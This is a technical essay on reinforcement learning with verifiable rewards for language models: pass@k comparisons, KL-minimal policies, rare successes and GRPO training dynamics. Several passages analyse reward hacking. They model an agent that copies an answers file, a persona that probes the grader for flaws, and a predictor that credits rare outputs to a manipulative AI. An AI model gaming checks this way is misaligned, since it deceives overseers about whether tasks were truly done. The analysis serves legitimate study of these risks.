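If the test had stopped at four attempts, the base model would have appeared unable to solve the dice puzzle. A strict verifier could have had the same effect. The base model often wrote its answers in a form that the checker did not recognize, such as a fraction in typesetting code, so Wu and colleagues had to clarify the prompts and extend the answer extraction before making the comparison. A correct answer in the wrong format is outside S, so part of what looks like a new ability may be a change in formatting.

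They also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, with each method. The RL method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41% with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36%, but with 256 attempts fine-tuning scored 67% and DAPO 55%. Relative to the base model, fine-tuning gained 28 Minerva questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. DAPO had a net loss on four of the six benchmarks, and fine-tuning had none. The starting model could therefore learn to solve more questions than it did with DAPO. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the fine-tuned model learned from outside solutions and the RL model learned only from its own.

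### The pass@k curves and their critics

Yue and colleagues had found the same crossover with smaller budgets, 128 rollouts per problem on most of the easier benchmarks and 1,024 on the harder ones. They also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems, including all 19 that its RL-trained counterpart solved. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved 20, 19 of which its starting model also solved.

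To test whether guessing explained the crossover, they first asked the base model for AIME answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it sometimes got right, which left 18. The base model still overtook the trained one as k grew. They then read the passing solutions to the hardest remaining problems, those with pass rates below 5%. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. These numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing accounts for the whole crossover.

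Their argument from *perplexity* is weaker. Perplexity is the exponential of the average number of nats per token, so a low value means that a model finds a text predictable. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's solutions to two problems had low perplexity under the base model, and concluded that the base model was already likely to produce them. Two problems is a small test, and an average per token also hides very large differences in the probability of whole texts. Wu and colleagues scored solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, to Olympiad questions that only ProRL had solved. The perplexity was 1.41 under the base model and 1.28 under ProRL, which makes a text of 1,000 tokens about 10^42 times more probable under ProRL. Even a ratio this large is little guide to p(S), for the same reason that the probability of any single text is little guide to it.

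ProRL's developers disagree with the conclusion that RL only sharpens. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they hold that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model at large k. They argue that the crossover is typical of areas such as mathematics, where base models have already been trained extensively. The counts above give this some support, because 39 of the 48 questions that ProRL-v2 gained were outside mathematics. But it also lost 113 questions outside mathematics, so the counts overall are still evidence against their position.

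In their follow-up paper, *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute the limit to the number of rollouts. They report that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, and they then continued training with 512. If a prompt has a success rate of 0.5%, a group of 16 rollouts has an 8% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 512 has a 92% chance. With 512 rollouts, the average mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0, compared with 62.0 when training continued with 16. Some benchmarks didn't improve under either setting, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for the harder problems. These scores measure success with a single attempt, so they cannot show whether the starting model could already solve the same problems given more attempts.

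Chen and colleagues object to using overall pass@k as evidence. A problem with one pass in eight rollouts is practically certain to be solved in 256, so further training on it cannot raise pass@256 and may narrow the policy. A decline in overall pass@k could therefore hide gains on other problems. They followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through training on MATH and found that some problems with no passes in 256 rollouts became solvable, but a larger number that had been solvable ended up with no passes in 256.

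In a second experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight current rollouts had failed. Unlike standard GRPO, their method can learn from such groups because it gives every failure a negative reward. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. This is evidence that RL need not shrink a model's coverage, but success on the selected problems was not necessarily improbable. They calculate that a model with a 5% success rate on a problem fails eight times in a row 66% of the time.

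Two other papers try to reconcile the findings. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning from hard problems expands what a model can solve but makes it forget how to solve easier ones, so the net result depends on which effect is larger. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without exploration from outside, RL mainly reweights what the model already samples. Both can be right if "already samples" includes rollouts that occur once in many thousands of attempts.

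### Low probability and negligible probability

A success rate is only negligible relative to the number of rollouts that a training run will draw. BroRL's longest run drew about 20 million. If every prompt had a success rate of one in 10,000, an evaluation with 1,024 rollouts per question would usually find nothing, yet the training run would see about 2,000 passes. (Theorists study a closely related quantity under the name *coverage*.)

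By this standard, the probability of success is merely low in most of the published cases. This is clearly true of the dice and graph-colouring puzzles and of nearly all the problems on the lists from Yue and colleagues, since the base model solved them within the evaluation budget. It is probably also true of much of Boxnet. The base model needed 16,384 attempts to solve as many of the Boxnet puzzles as ProRL solved with 512, and it was still solving more as attempts increased, so ProRL's lead there looks so far like a 32-fold gain in efficiency.

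For the other cases, sampling gives only an upper limit on the base model's success rate. That limit is roughly 0.04% to 0.3% for the 48 questions that ProRL-v2 gained, depending on the sampling budget, and 1.2% for the problems that Chen and colleagues tracked. It is 2.3% for the DELTA coding tasks, which researchers selected because the base model failed all 128 attempts. In any of these cases, the true rate could be one in 10,000 or one in 10^50. None of these experiments therefore shows whether RL taught a model to solve a problem that the base model had only a negligible chance of solving.

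The trained model offers a way to narrow the range from below. Let q be its distribution over passing rollouts on one question. The identity behind the nearest-policy rule implies that D(q ‖ p) is at least −ln p(S), and therefore

p(S) ≥ exp(−D(q ‖ p))

If the trained model's passing rollouts diverge from the base model by 12 nats, then the base model's success rate was at least 6 in a million. Researchers can estimate this divergence by scoring the rollouts under both models, without waiting for the base model to succeed. The bound is only useful if the divergence is small, and the divergence can easily reach hundreds of nats over thousands of tokens. In that case, the base model's success rate could still be anywhere below the upper limit from sampling.

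## What the nearest-policy rule still predicts when success is rare

Even if the base model succeeds only once in 10^50 attempts, the nearest-policy rule makes a definite prediction about the trained model. The argument is short:

1. Training selects p(·|S), the base model conditioned on success.
2. p(·|S) exists whenever p(S) is above zero, and a softmax practically guarantees that it is.
3. Conditioning preserves the ratios between rewarded behaviours.
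4. So the base model's preferences decide between successes, however rare all of them are.

The second and third steps are arithmetic, but the first may not hold. It requires training to find successes, and it depends on the optimizer, because plain gradient ascent on a table of logits favours whichever success was more common at the start.

The optimizer problem gets much worse when success is rare. Suppose a tabular policy has one logit for each of two rewarded outputs and one for failure, and the first output starts out twice as likely as the second. If they start at 20% and 10%, the ratio grows to about 2.4 to 1 by the time the success rate reaches 50%. If they start at two in a million and one in a million, it grows to about 500 to 1 by the same point. The natural policy gradient would keep it at 2 to 1 in both cases. So it is safer to predict which of the two outputs will be more common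 than to predict their proportions.

Suppose, though, that training does reach p(·|S). What would that policy look like when success is very rare?

### The least improbable way

The best support for the rule comes from the theory of large deviations, the branch of probability that deals with very rare events. Draw n times, independently, from a distribution Q, and write down how often each outcome occurs. Sanov's theorem, which Csiszar, Cover and Choi (1987), in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*, state for finitely many outcomes, gives the probability that these frequencies land in some unusual set Π. As n grows, the probability shrinks roughly like

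exp( −n · D(P* ‖ Q) )

where P* is the distribution in Π with the smallest KL divergence from Q. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, had already treated the search for P* as a projection onto a convex set, which is where the term "information projection" fits in.

A companion result, the Gibbs conditioning principle, describes the individual draws when the frequencies do land in Π. For large n, any fixed number of these draws behave like independent draws from P*, the least improbable distribution in Π.

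For example, suppose an agent attempts 100 independent subtasks, gets each one right half the time, and earns the reward only if it gets at least 90 right. The probability of success is 1.5 × 10^−17. The nearest distribution that meets the requirement has a 90% success rate on each subtask, and the successful rollouts closely match this rate. The agent gets exactly 90 right in 89% of them, so conditioning on success produces an agent that only just passes.

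The principle describes the limit of large n, but it is already quite accurate in this example. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) gives an identity for finite n that splits the surprisal of the rare event, −ln p(S), into two parts. Here the surprisal is 38.7 nats. Raising the success rate on every subtask to 90% accounts for 37.1 nats, and the slight dependence that conditioning creates between subtasks accounts for the other 1.6.

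Now suppose that in one rollout in a billion, the agent comes across a file with the answers and copies them. This is about 65 million times more likely than passing by ordinary luck, so practically every success now comes from copying the file instead of doing somewhat better on everything.

*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states the principle for a convex set Π, and Csiszar and colleagues require the nearest distribution to be unique. A task that the agent can pass in two quite different ways may violate both conditions. According to *Conditional Equi-concentration of Types*, if several separate distributions tie for nearest, the draws behave like an equal mixture of them, with each whole sequence following one of them. An exact tie is unlikely, however, and the effect of a small difference grows quickly with sequence length. If one way of succeeding is 0.35 nats per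 step from the base model and another is 0.37, the first is e^20, or nearly 500 million, times more likely over 1,000 steps, other things being equal. So even if training preserved every ratio perfectly, one kind of success would often dominate on long tasks.

The tokens of a rollout are not independent draws, so these theorems don't prove anything about language models. The formula for p(·|S) still applies, because it is exact for any distribution and any length. The theorems add a description of what a typical rare success looks like.

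### One action at a time

It is often easier to see what p(·|S) does by following it through a rollout. Write h for the prompt and everything that has happened so far, and V(h) for the chance that the base model will eventually succeed from that point. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned policy takes action a with probability

p(a | h, S) = p(a | h) · V(h, a) / V(h)

where V(h, a) is the chance of later success after taking a. The base probability of each action gets multiplied by the chance that the action leads to success, and dividing by V(h) makes the results sum to one. Csiszar and colleagues derive a similar formula for a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the chain makes no forbidden move for a very long time, each transition occurs with its original probability multiplied by a factor for how well the next state is placed to keep avoiding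 forbidden moves.

Under the formula, an action that doesn't affect the chance of success keeps the same probability. A base model that writes code comments in British spelling should still do so after training, if the checker doesn't test spelling and spelling is unrelated to whether the code works.

Actions that do affect success can change completely. Suppose the base model has two routes to a solution:

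| Route | Base model takes it | Success rate on the route | Takes it and succeeds | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 in a million | 8% |
| B | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 in a million | 92% |

The KL-minimal policy takes route B about 92% of the time, although the base model usually takes route A, so the nearest policy need not be similar to the base model. It is 11.4 nats from the base model. The change of route accounts for only 1.8 of those, and always succeeding on the chosen route accounts for the other 9.6. A policy that always succeeded but kept the original 90–10 split would be farther away, at 13.4 nats, because the base model is much less likely to succeed on route A than on route B.

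Scaling both success rates by the same factor does not change the split, so the rule still predicts it however small p(S) is. If both rates were 10^20 times lower, the KL-minimal policy would still take route B 92% of the time.

The prediction needs a correction when an agent acts in a random environment. Suppose one action always succeeds, but the base model takes it in only 0.1% of rollouts. In the rest, it takes a gamble that succeeds 10% of the time by chance. About 99% of the successful rollouts contain the gamble, yet a policy that copied the actions in those rollouts would succeed only 11% of the time, because it can't copy the luck. The nearest policy that always succeeds takes the safe action every time, and its divergence from the base model is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The divergence that Müller and Cayci use avoids this mistake because it compares only the action probabilities in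 the states that the policy visits. When a model writes text for a fixed checker, all the randomness is in its own sampling, so the problem doesn't arise.

### Why distance is not difficulty

The KL-minimal policy is −ln p(S) nats from the base model, so the distance stays modest even when success is extremely rare. If p(S) falls from 10^−6 to 10^−30, the distance grows fivefold, from 13.8 to 69.1 nats, while the expected number of rollouts needed for the first success grows from 10^6 to 10^30.

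The mismatch is even clearer for a partly trained policy. Balsubramani (2026), in *The concentration game*, treats relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) as a budget, and asks how much a distribution can gain while staying within a given number of nats of the prior. We can ask the same question about the success rate. The nearest policy with success rate J is at a distance of

J · ln( J / p(S) ) + (1 − J) · ln( (1 − J) / (1 − p(S)) )

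When p(S) is 10^−30, the nearest policy that succeeds 1% of the time is only 0.63 nats from the base model, and going from 1% to 100% takes another 68.4 nats. But if only full success is rewarded, reaching 1% is the harder part, because no feasible number of rollouts would contain a success. Once the policy succeeds 1% of the time, a few hundred rollouts usually contain several successes, which is enough for training to make progress.

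Nor does the distance distinguish a long task, whose parts could be rewarded separately, from a task that needs a single missing idea.

### Errors in very small probabilities

According to the rule, the ratio between two tiny probabilities can determine whether a trained model solves problems or cheats. That ratio may be unreliable, because pretraining constrains it only weakly. The loss is the average of −ln p over the training text, so an event that almost never happens contributes almost nothing.

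Suppose an event has a true probability of 10^−9 in some context, and the model gives it 10^−12, a thousandfold error. The expected extra loss each time that context comes up is about

10^−9 · ln(1,000) − 10^−9 ≈ 5.9 × 10^−9 nats

The term is subtracted because the probability taken from the rare event goes to the other outcomes. An error in the other direction, with the model giving the event a probability of 10^−6, adds about 10^−6 nats to the loss, which is roughly 170 times as much but still tiny. The event would also occur only about once in a billion such contexts, so the training data may contain no examples of it.

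If two probabilities can each be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, their ratio can be wrong by a factor of a million. A base model that gives a reward hack a probability of one in a billion and an honest solution one in a trillion could easily have ranked them the other way. The hack's higher probability might be an accident of how the network assigns probabilities to outputs that its training data did not cover.

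The rule doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because p is whatever distribution the model actually has. If the model overrates the probability of a hack by a factor of 1,000, then p(·|S) contains correspondingly more hacking, and the rule correctly predicts this. The errors are a problem for people who try to apply the rule by asking what human authors would probably write, or who carry a ratio over from one model to another.

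Many improbable rollouts are chains of fairly ordinary choices, and pretraining penalizes errors in the probabilities of ordinary choices. Nine choices with a probability of 10% each have a joint probability of 10^−9. If the model gives each choice 10.5% instead of 10%, its joint probability is only 55% too high. The error can be much larger in long rollouts. A relative error of 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 choices changes the joint probability by a factor of about 21,000. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical factor is only about 1.4.

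Whether or not it comes from an I-projection, a predicted ratio between two behaviours deserves some trust if both are short chains of familiar steps, or if the gap between them is far larger than any plausible error. It deserves very little if the rollout depends on a single step that is itself a one-in-a-billion event, as when a superhuman solution needs an idea that hardly appears in any training text.

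### How many ways there are to succeed

The probability of a strategy, like p(S), is a sum over many rollouts, so it depends on how many ways there are to carry out the strategy.

This explains why the agent with 100 subtasks only just passes. The base model has an independent 50% chance of getting each subtask right, so every particular pattern of right and wrong answers has the same probability, 1 in 2^100. Only one pattern has all 100 right, but about 17 trillion have exactly 90 right, so that score is far more likely than a perfect one.

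The number of ways to write a solution can also reverse a comparison between a hack and an honest program. A hack might consist of one exact command with a probability of 10^−12, while each version of the honest program has a probability of only 10^−40. If there are 10^30 honest versions, with different names, comments and orderings, their total probability is 10^−10, so the KL-minimal policy is honest about 99% of the time. Someone who scored one example of each under the base model would wrongly conclude that the hack was 10^28 times more likely.

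If the model were a table with a separate logit for each text, plain gradient ascent would instead favour the most probable single output, which here is the hack. In a real network, a step that reinforces one version of the honest program will usually reinforce many other versions too. How much of the reinforcement they share depends on the network and can't be determined from the base probabilities alone.

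The difficulty of counting is mostly practical. Sampling handles it, since every successful rollout counts towards its strategy whatever its exact wording. If a strategy is too rare to sample directly, researchers can sometimes estimate its probability in stages. Suppose a strategy has four recognizable stages, and 1% of attempts at each stage succeed. The total probability is 10^−8, so direct sampling would take about a billion rollouts to produce ten successes. Starting 1,000 attempts from the beginning of each stage would produce about ten successes per stage, for a total of 4,000 partial rollouts.

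The method works only if the starting points for each stage are typical of the rollouts that reach it. It also requires recognizable stages, so it suits long tasks better than tasks that depend on a single insight.

### Who would have written such an answer?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses language models as predictors of text and counts RL with a KL penalty as one way of conditioning such a predictor. Conditioning on a piece of text changes which sources of that text are likely under the predictor. For example, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game of chess would have been two exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly a computer in 2022.

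The same shift could happen with other extraordinary work. A predictor conditioned on a complete solution to a hard research problem, dated a year from now, has to weigh two unlikely explanations. Human researchers might have made astonishing progress, or a powerful AI might have written the solution, possibly to manipulate whoever reads it. The shift could happen even if the training data contains no text by such an AI, as long as the predictor gives some probability to one existing.

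Hubinger and colleagues argue that a request is unsafe if its result is too improbable, because the predictor may then attribute the result to a malign superintelligence. Such an AI could produce almost any observation, so the probability of the observation given the AI is close to one. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to such an AI existing. If humans would produce the requested result with probability one in 10,000, the AI accounts for about 1% of the cases where the result appears, but if that probability is one in a billion, the AI accounts for 99.9% of them. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning alone cannot safely elicit abilities beyond any conceivable human society, and one option they discuss is to ask for less.

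This applies the step-by-step formula to authors instead of routes. Authors whom the base model rarely imitates can make up most of p(·|S) if their work succeeds much more often than that of others. A model that mostly imitates decent people may therefore mostly imitate other people after training, contrary to a reassuring reading of the rule.

Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that this might not happen, because the predictor might infer a less sinister background. An extraordinary result in alignment research might imply a world in which the whole field is more advanced, which would limit how strange the predictions become. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure whether models trained by RL from human feedback are best understood as predictors.

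A more serious problem with applying their argument to RL is that the reward depends on what the model actually produces. A weak chess model that imitates a world-class engine still plays weak chess. In the formula, V is the model's own success rate while it imitates an author, not the author's success rate. Imitating a superintelligence therefore helps only if it makes the model's own rollouts pass more often.

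Conditioning on success might sometimes change which character the model writes as. A model that imitates beginners will reproduce their mistakes, and a more capable character would avoid them. Fooling the checker can also be easier than solving the problem. Suppose the base model writes as a conscientious expert 99.99% of the time and then passes once in 100 million attempts. In the remaining 0.01%, it writes as an AI that looks for flaws in the grader, and passes once in 100. The second character then accounts for 99% of the successes. Hubinger and colleagues note that conditioning can only use observations, such as what a camera shows, rather than the facts behind them. A reward has the same limitation, since the set of successes S contains whatever the checker accepts. What such a character would do on other tasks depends on how the network generalizes.

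### Which predictions survive

If training reaches p(·|S), several predictions hold at any success rate above zero:

- If one kind of success has nearly all of p(S), the trained model will succeed in that way, even if the base model hardly ever behaves like that.
- Habits with no connection to success will keep their original frequency.
- If the reward requires a minimum score and higher scores quickly become rarer, most successes will only just reach the minimum.

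Others hold only as statements about ratios:

- The split between honest solutions and hacks depends on their relative total probabilities and not on how rare they both are. It is predictable if someone can estimate both totals, or if one is larger by much more than the likely error.
- Under plain gradient ascent, even a known ratio is a poor guide to the final proportions, and the commonest single output may matter more than the commonest strategy.

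And some inferences fail:

- A small KL divergence from the base model does not imply that the trained model behaves much like it.
- The distance −ln p(S) does not indicate how much training the task will take.
- The probability of one example does not reveal how common its strategy will be.
- In a random environment, the actions that precede lucky successes are not necessarily the ones that a reliable policy would take.

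## What happens before the first reward

The base model's relative probabilities for different successes can affect the outcome only if training samples a success to reinforce. When success is very rare, a run may use most or all of its training budget without finding one. The outcome then depends on how long the first success takes and how the policy changes before then.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

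Because GRPO scores each rollout against its group's average, a group of 16 failures provides no training signal, even if one of them is a nearly complete proof. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out that only the KL penalty then remains, if the recipe includes one. The penalty has no effect until other prompts move the policy, because the divergence from the base model starts at its minimum. After that, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the base model.

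All G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − s)^G, where s is the success rate. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to find the success rate below which most groups carry no signal. For groups of 16, that threshold is about 4%. At a success rate of one in a million, only one such group in 62,500 contains a success.

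Some methods try to handle groups in which all the rewards are equal, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) gives a short overview. DAPO discards these groups and samples new ones, which avoids useless updates but still requires the sampling. At a success rate of one in a million, it would still need about a million rollouts to find one informative group. RL-ZVP instead constructs advantages for these groups from the policy's uncertainty at each token. The policy then changes, but the reward has provided no information about which direction leads to success.

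Finer credit assignment doesn't help on its own. Prakash and Buvanesh tried VinePPO, which values each intermediate step by running extra rollouts from it, on the graph-search task that their base model never solved. All the extra rollouts failed too, so every step had a value of zero, and the reward that was meant to be dense provided no more signal than the original one.

### How long the first success takes

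Suppose a training run uses 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt for 1,000 steps, for a total of 768,000 rollouts. If every prompt has the same success rate s and the policy does not change, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^768,000.

| Success rate | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | 7.7 | 99.95% |
| 10^−6 | 0.77 | 54% |
| 10^−7 | 0.077 | 7% |
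| 10^−9 | 0.00077 | 0.08% |

If the success rate is 10^−9 per rollout, an even chance of at least one success requires about 690 million rollouts. If the prompts differ in difficulty, the average success rate determines the expected number of successes, but the first successes will mostly come from the easiest prompts.

### Exact gradients are slow too

This might look like a problem of sampling noise, which a good enough estimate of the gradient would solve. But suppose a computer could work out the exact gradient by averaging over every possible rollout, including the one in a million that passes. For a table policy with one logit for success and one for failure, the softmax gradient formula gives a success rate J that grows at the rate

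dJ/dt = 2J²(1 − J)²

Under the standard policy gradient, a small success rate J grows in proportion to J² for two reasons. A rare success contributes little to the expected reward, so its logit rises slowly, and raising the logit of a rare output adds little probability. Starting from a small success rate ε, the policy takes about 1/(2ε) units of time to reach 50%. Under the natural policy gradient, J grows at a rate of J(1 − J), and the time is about ln(1/ε).

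| Starting success rate | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 500,000 | 13.8 |
| 10^−9 | 500 million | 20.7 |

The units depend on the learning rate, so comparisons are more useful within a column than across columns. Under the ordinary gradient, raising the success rate from one in a million to two in a million takes half of the 500,000 units, while raising it from 1% to 50% takes only about 54 units.

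Two other results suggest that these figures are optimistic for real tasks. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the best of three actions starts with a probability of 1% and the second best with 5%. Exact gradient ascent first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the logit of the right action falls at first. In most states, it keeps falling until the policy has improved in another state two places along the chain.

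The natural gradient's speed is also misleading, because an exact gradient already contains the information that a success exists. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, studied policies that learn from their own samples. The sampled version divides the reward by the probability of the sampled action to keep the estimate unbiased. With a pass-or-fail reward, failures leave the policy unchanged, so a one-in-a-million success still takes about a million samples to find. The first success then raises its own logit by a million times the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the logit rises by 10,000, which makes that output nearly certain after a single update.

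Mei and colleagues prove that this version can settle permanently on any action, including a bad one that happens to earn some reward. The ordinary softmax gradient, by contrast, converges in probability to the best action. They also prove that, without outside information, any method that converges faster than 1/t must sometimes end at the wrong action. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports a similar risk for the natural gradient and shows that the risk depends on the baseline, the number the algorithm subtracts from each reward.

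### The first success is a random draw

There is a more encouraging result for the nearest-policy rule. As long as the policy has not moved, every rollout is an independent draw from the base model. The probability that the first success is a particular rollout y is the sum, over every possible number k of earlier failures, of

(1 − p(S))^k · p(y)

and this sum equals p(y)/p(S), which is p(y | S). So the first success is an exact draw from the KL-minimal policy, however rare success is. The length of the wait makes no difference, so this also holds among only those runs that find a success within their budget.

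The first success therefore has the right distribution across many runs, but each run has only one first success. Suppose 60% of a base model's rare successes sort a list and 40% use a lookup table. If training makes whichever method succeeds first nearly certain, 60% of runs will produce a model that almost always sorts, and 40% will produce one that almost always uses the table. The nearest-policy rule predicts a 60–40 mixture within every run. A single trained model would therefore appear to contradict the rule, even though pooling a hundred runs with different random seeds would give the predicted proportions.

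Whether a run locks in on its first success depends on how strongly training reacts to it. In a simple model of this, each time training finds a success, it multiplies that output's probability by a fixed factor and leaves the other successes alone. Outputs that training has found become easier to find again, so one of them eventually takes over. For two successes, one of which starts out twice as likely as the other, the results are:

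| Effect of one find on that output's probability | Runs in which the commoner success takes over |
|---|---|
| Rises by 10% | 99% |
| Doubles | 80% |
| Rises tenfold | 70% |
| Rises so much that the first find settles it | 67% |

With small steps, the more common success nearly always wins, as it does under exact gradient ascent on the logits. With very large steps, it wins in two-thirds of runs, which is its share of p(·|S). The proportions given by the nearest-policy rule appear only with very large steps, and only as frequencies across runs.

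Real training is hard to place in this table, but several features of GRPO make it react strongly to a lone success. One success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, while each failure has −0.26. In a group of G rollouts, a lone success has an advantage of √(G − 1), so larger groups give it more weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes this disproportionate weight as a flaw. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) adds that when successes are rare, the update is noisy because it depends on very few samples, often one. The update also reinforces any accidental features of the successful rollout.

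The optimizer can amplify the reaction further. Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients were. After a long stretch of zero gradients, this estimate is close to zero. At Adam's default settings, a single gradient then moves each weight immediately by about three times the learning rate, almost regardless of how small the gradient was. Momentum continues the movement, bringing the total to about 30 times the learning rate. This happens only if nothing else, such as easier prompts, has been supplying gradients.

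### Drift before the first success

The policy usually changes before the first success on a hard task, because other tasks in the same run and rewards for correct formatting update the weights. The first success is then a draw from the current policy conditioned on success, π_t(·|S), rather than from p(·|S). Developers sometimes cause this change on purpose. For example, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives partial credit for each passed test to move a model out of the region where every reward is zero.

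Suppose a recipe also rewards the model for putting its answer in a box, and the policy learns to do this every time without changing the relative probabilities of responses that already had one. If half of the honest solutions already had a box but only 1% of the hacks did, the odds shift 50-fold towards honest solutions before either has earned the main reward. A different format could shift the odds towards hacks instead.

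Drift can also be much harder to notice. If a hack is 10,000 times more likely than an honest solution, the honest solution needs a relative gain of 9.2 nats to become equally likely. For a solution of 3,000 tokens, this is 0.003 nats per token, so making each token 0.3% more likely on average would be enough. Training on unrelated mathematics could plausibly cause a change of this size in either direction.

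An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being less predictable. If the policy is a table with a separate probability for each output, following the natural gradient of the bonus alone raises every probability to the same power, which is less than one, and rescales the results to sum to one. When that power has fallen to one half, an output that was 10,000 times as likely as another is only 100 times as likely. But the bonus also spreads probability over the failures, which usually far outnumber the successes, so the total success rate may fall.

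Prakash and Buvanesh saw destructive drift. One of their methods trains the model to produce at least one correct answer in N attempts, and weights failures very heavily on questions the model nearly always fails. On an easier version of the graph task, which ordinary RL could solve, this method made the model repeat the same characters, and the success rate stayed at zero. A stronger KL penalty at the start prevented the collapse but did not produce any successes. When nothing has succeeded, lowering the probability of failures moves probability to other outputs, almost all of which also fail.

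### What coverage theory proves

So far, the calculations have assumed fairly simple algorithms. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer method of exploration could avoid the wait. Their main quantity is the *coverage coefficient*, the largest factor by which the best KL-penalized policy π* raises the probability of any output:

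C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / p(y | x)

For one prompt with a pass-or-fail reward and a penalty of strength β, the closed form of π* gives

C = 1 / ( p(S) + (1 − p(S)) · e^(−1/β) )

With a weak penalty, C is close to 1/p(S), the expected number of rollouts needed to find a success. If p(S) is 10^−9 and β is 0.04, C is about 990 million. If β is 0.1, C is only about 22,000, but that is because even the best policy under this stronger penalty succeeds only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

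Foster and colleagues count the responses an algorithm generates separately from those it sends to be graded. Their lower bound applies to the number generated. In the worst case, any algorithm that sends fewer than an eighth of all possible responses to be graded must generate a number of responses at least proportional to the smallest of C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2), where d is the number of features the model uses to describe a response. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class it is searching, not just the base model.

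In the proof, only one response among many is rewarded, and the algorithm is not told which. It can draw about C responses from the base model to find it, or search the parameter space blindly for a policy that makes that response common, which takes time exponential in d.

The number of graded responses can be much smaller. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and grades a pair only when its two responses differ in a way that the graded data does not yet cover. It then fits a model of the reward, uses that model to filter further samples from the base model, and grades some of the results to improve the fit. The number of grades depends on d and the desired accuracy but not on C, while the number of generated samples still grows in proportion to C. Even the finished policy may need about C draws from the base model to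 produce a single answer, so the amount of sampling remains a practical obstacle at a success rate of 10^−9.

The reduction in grading also depends on strong assumptions. The policies must have the form p(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β), normalized, with fixed features φ, and this class must contain the best policy. Differences in reward are then linear in the features, so grading a failure can provide information about unseen successes. Foster and colleagues suggest that this setup might approximate post-training in which the network's features hardly change, and they leave more general networks as an open problem.

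The SpannerSampling paper also proves a limit on exploration bonuses in the training objective. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm that explores only with policies from the class being trained can be efficient in both grading and running time. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because its filtering step produces policies outside the class.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about how many graded responses training needs. Each prompt in their model has exactly one correct response, and the verifier reports only whether the answer matches it. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of graded responses their policy gradient method needs grows in proportion to 1/α. Where the base model is hardly better than guessing, that number can be exponential in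 the length of the response, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In their experiments, prompts whose probability of a correct response started near zero stayed there when only the final answer earned reward. The two papers probably differ because a wrong answer in the second setting rules out that answer and very little else.

Foster and colleagues also distinguish tasks that are hard because they are long from tasks that are hard because the base model rarely produces a necessary step. They define a token-level coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any single next token. With a weak penalty, this factor is V(h, a)/V(h), the factor by which one action multiplies the chance of eventual success. Suppose a task consists of 1,000 choices, the base model gets each one right half the time, and any error makes the response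 fail. The coverage of the whole response is 2^1,000, but the token-level coefficient is 2. Another of their algorithms needs resources that grow only polynomially with the token-level coefficient, if the best policy has the right form at every token and the algorithm can restart from any partial response. If a proof instead depends on one token with a probability of 10^−9, both coefficients are about a billion, and the algorithm offers no advantage.

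### Keeping rare successes alive

Recent methods for language models are less ambitious than the theory. They are meant to keep training from eliminating unusual behaviour that might later be useful, while still sampling only from the policy itself.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) study words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They found that during GRPO training, the model gradually stops sampling these words at low probability, so they appear mostly where it is already confident. Their remedy, Lp-Reg, removes every token with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely token, since they assume these are mostly noise, and rescales the rest. It then penalizes the policy for moving away from this filtered distribution. The penalty applies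 only to tokens that survive the filter, are among the least probable 0.5% or 1% in the batch, and occur in a rollout with a negative advantage.

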